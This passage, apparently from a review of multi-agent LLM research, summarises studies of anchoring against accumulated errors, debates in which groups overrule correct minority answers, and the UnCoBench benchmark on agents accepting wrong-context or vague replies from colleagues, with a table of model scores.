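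Avestimehr and colleagues propose "anchoring", which pulls each new generator back towards a fixed original one. They prove that this limits how far stored items can distort later generation. It does not remove wrong items from the store, so as discoveries become rarer, the system still needs a more accurate verifier, perhaps with help from human experts. The analysis is mathematical, and no experiment has tested it on a working system. VIVA LA VIDA did not retrain its provers, so only the part of the analysis about accumulation applies to it directly.

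### Correct objections that groups ignore

A correct objection is useful only if the other agents act on it. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) studies debates in which several agents answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own. It covers 3,211 debates that lasted more than one round and ended in a wrong answer, on subjects including medicine, finance, ethics and programming. The agents ran on open-weight models with 3 billion to 120 billion parameters.

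Groups usually failed to benefit from a correct minority. Across the six subjects where Pitre and colleagues measured this, agents who started in the minority with the correct answer lost the argument in 13.5% of debates and changed the outcome in 5.8%. The difference was largest on ethics questions, where the figures were 28.8% and 1.9%. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a similar case in which a correct minority view collapsed under criticism from other agents.

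Reasoning errors appeared in about 35% of both successful and failed debates, but successful groups corrected them more often. Agents held on to a wrong interpretation of the question in 60% of failed debates but only 8% of successful ones. Some of this difference is unavoidable, because a group that keeps a wrong interpretation to the end will usually give a wrong answer.

Giving agents better evidence reduced failures much more than reorganising them did. On two sets of questions that require combining several facts, letting agents search for documents cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4%. Increasing the group from three agents to seven had no significant effect on failures, and the larger groups suppressed correct minorities more often.

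Pitre and colleagues recommend keeping minority answers on record and checking the evidence for them before the group decides, but they did not test this procedure. They also trained a program to predict communication errors one round in advance, using signals such as how often agents change their answers. Its predictions of whether a group would agree too early were 66% accurate, compared with 56% for a rule that never gives a warning. They tested only the predictions, so it remains unknown whether acting on the warnings would improve the answers.

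### Accepting a colleague's wrong answer

Agents also accept wrong information without group pressure. *Beyond Perfect Teammates* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures this with a benchmark called UnCoBench. A main agent must decide which of three candidates, if any, meets a list of conditions, and then calculate a figure such as the candidate's total pay. It has to ask other agents for the necessary facts, which they hold in private records.

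Each of the 1,000 tasks has four versions. In one, every colleague answers correctly. In each of the others, one colleague gives a fact from the wrong context, gives an answer too vague to use, or misses the first request. In the wrong-context version, for example, the main agent may need a candidate's clearance status for March and receive the status for April. The main agent can always get the right information by asking again. The table gives the percentage of tasks that each of four models solved, out of the 13 models tested.

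| Model | Reliable colleagues | Wrong context | Vague answer | Missed request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.7 | 45.8 | 77.0 | 97.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.7 | 90.7 | 95.7 | 95.8 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 99.3 | 74.1 | 88.5 | 99.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 92.6 | 14.5 | 73.8 | 89.3 |

A missing answer did little damage because these models noticed it and asked again, but a plausible answer to the wrong question did much more. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 were almost equally good with reliable colleagues, but when the context was wrong, GPT-5.6 Sol followed up in only 46.6% of runs, compared with 90.8% for Claude Opus 5. An orchestrator therefore cannot use a model's performance on tasks with good information to judge how well it will check its colleagues' work.

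Several faults at once were harder still to handle. When three colleague agents each failed in a different way, the six models in Huang et al.'s reported results solved between 5.8% and 45.2% of the tasks.

Huang and colleagues tested a remedy on six models by giving the main agent increasingly specific hints, first that something needed fixing, then which reply was at fault, then what was wrong with it, and finally what to ask. When the replies were vague, all six models came close to their normal scores. When the replies came from the wrong context, four did, but the other two remained far below theirs even when told exactly what to ask.

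Most of these models can therefore repair the fault once a hint reveals it. But Huang and colleagues could write the hints only because they had planted the faults, while an orchestrator has to find them. Sometimes a simple check at the handoff would be enough to do so. If agent B asks for the exchange rate on 7 July and receives the rate for 7 August, a script can compare the two dates, provided the reply has to include one. The scripted checks in *Maat* could serve this purpose, but the paper describes its coverage of MAST's failure modes as conceptual.
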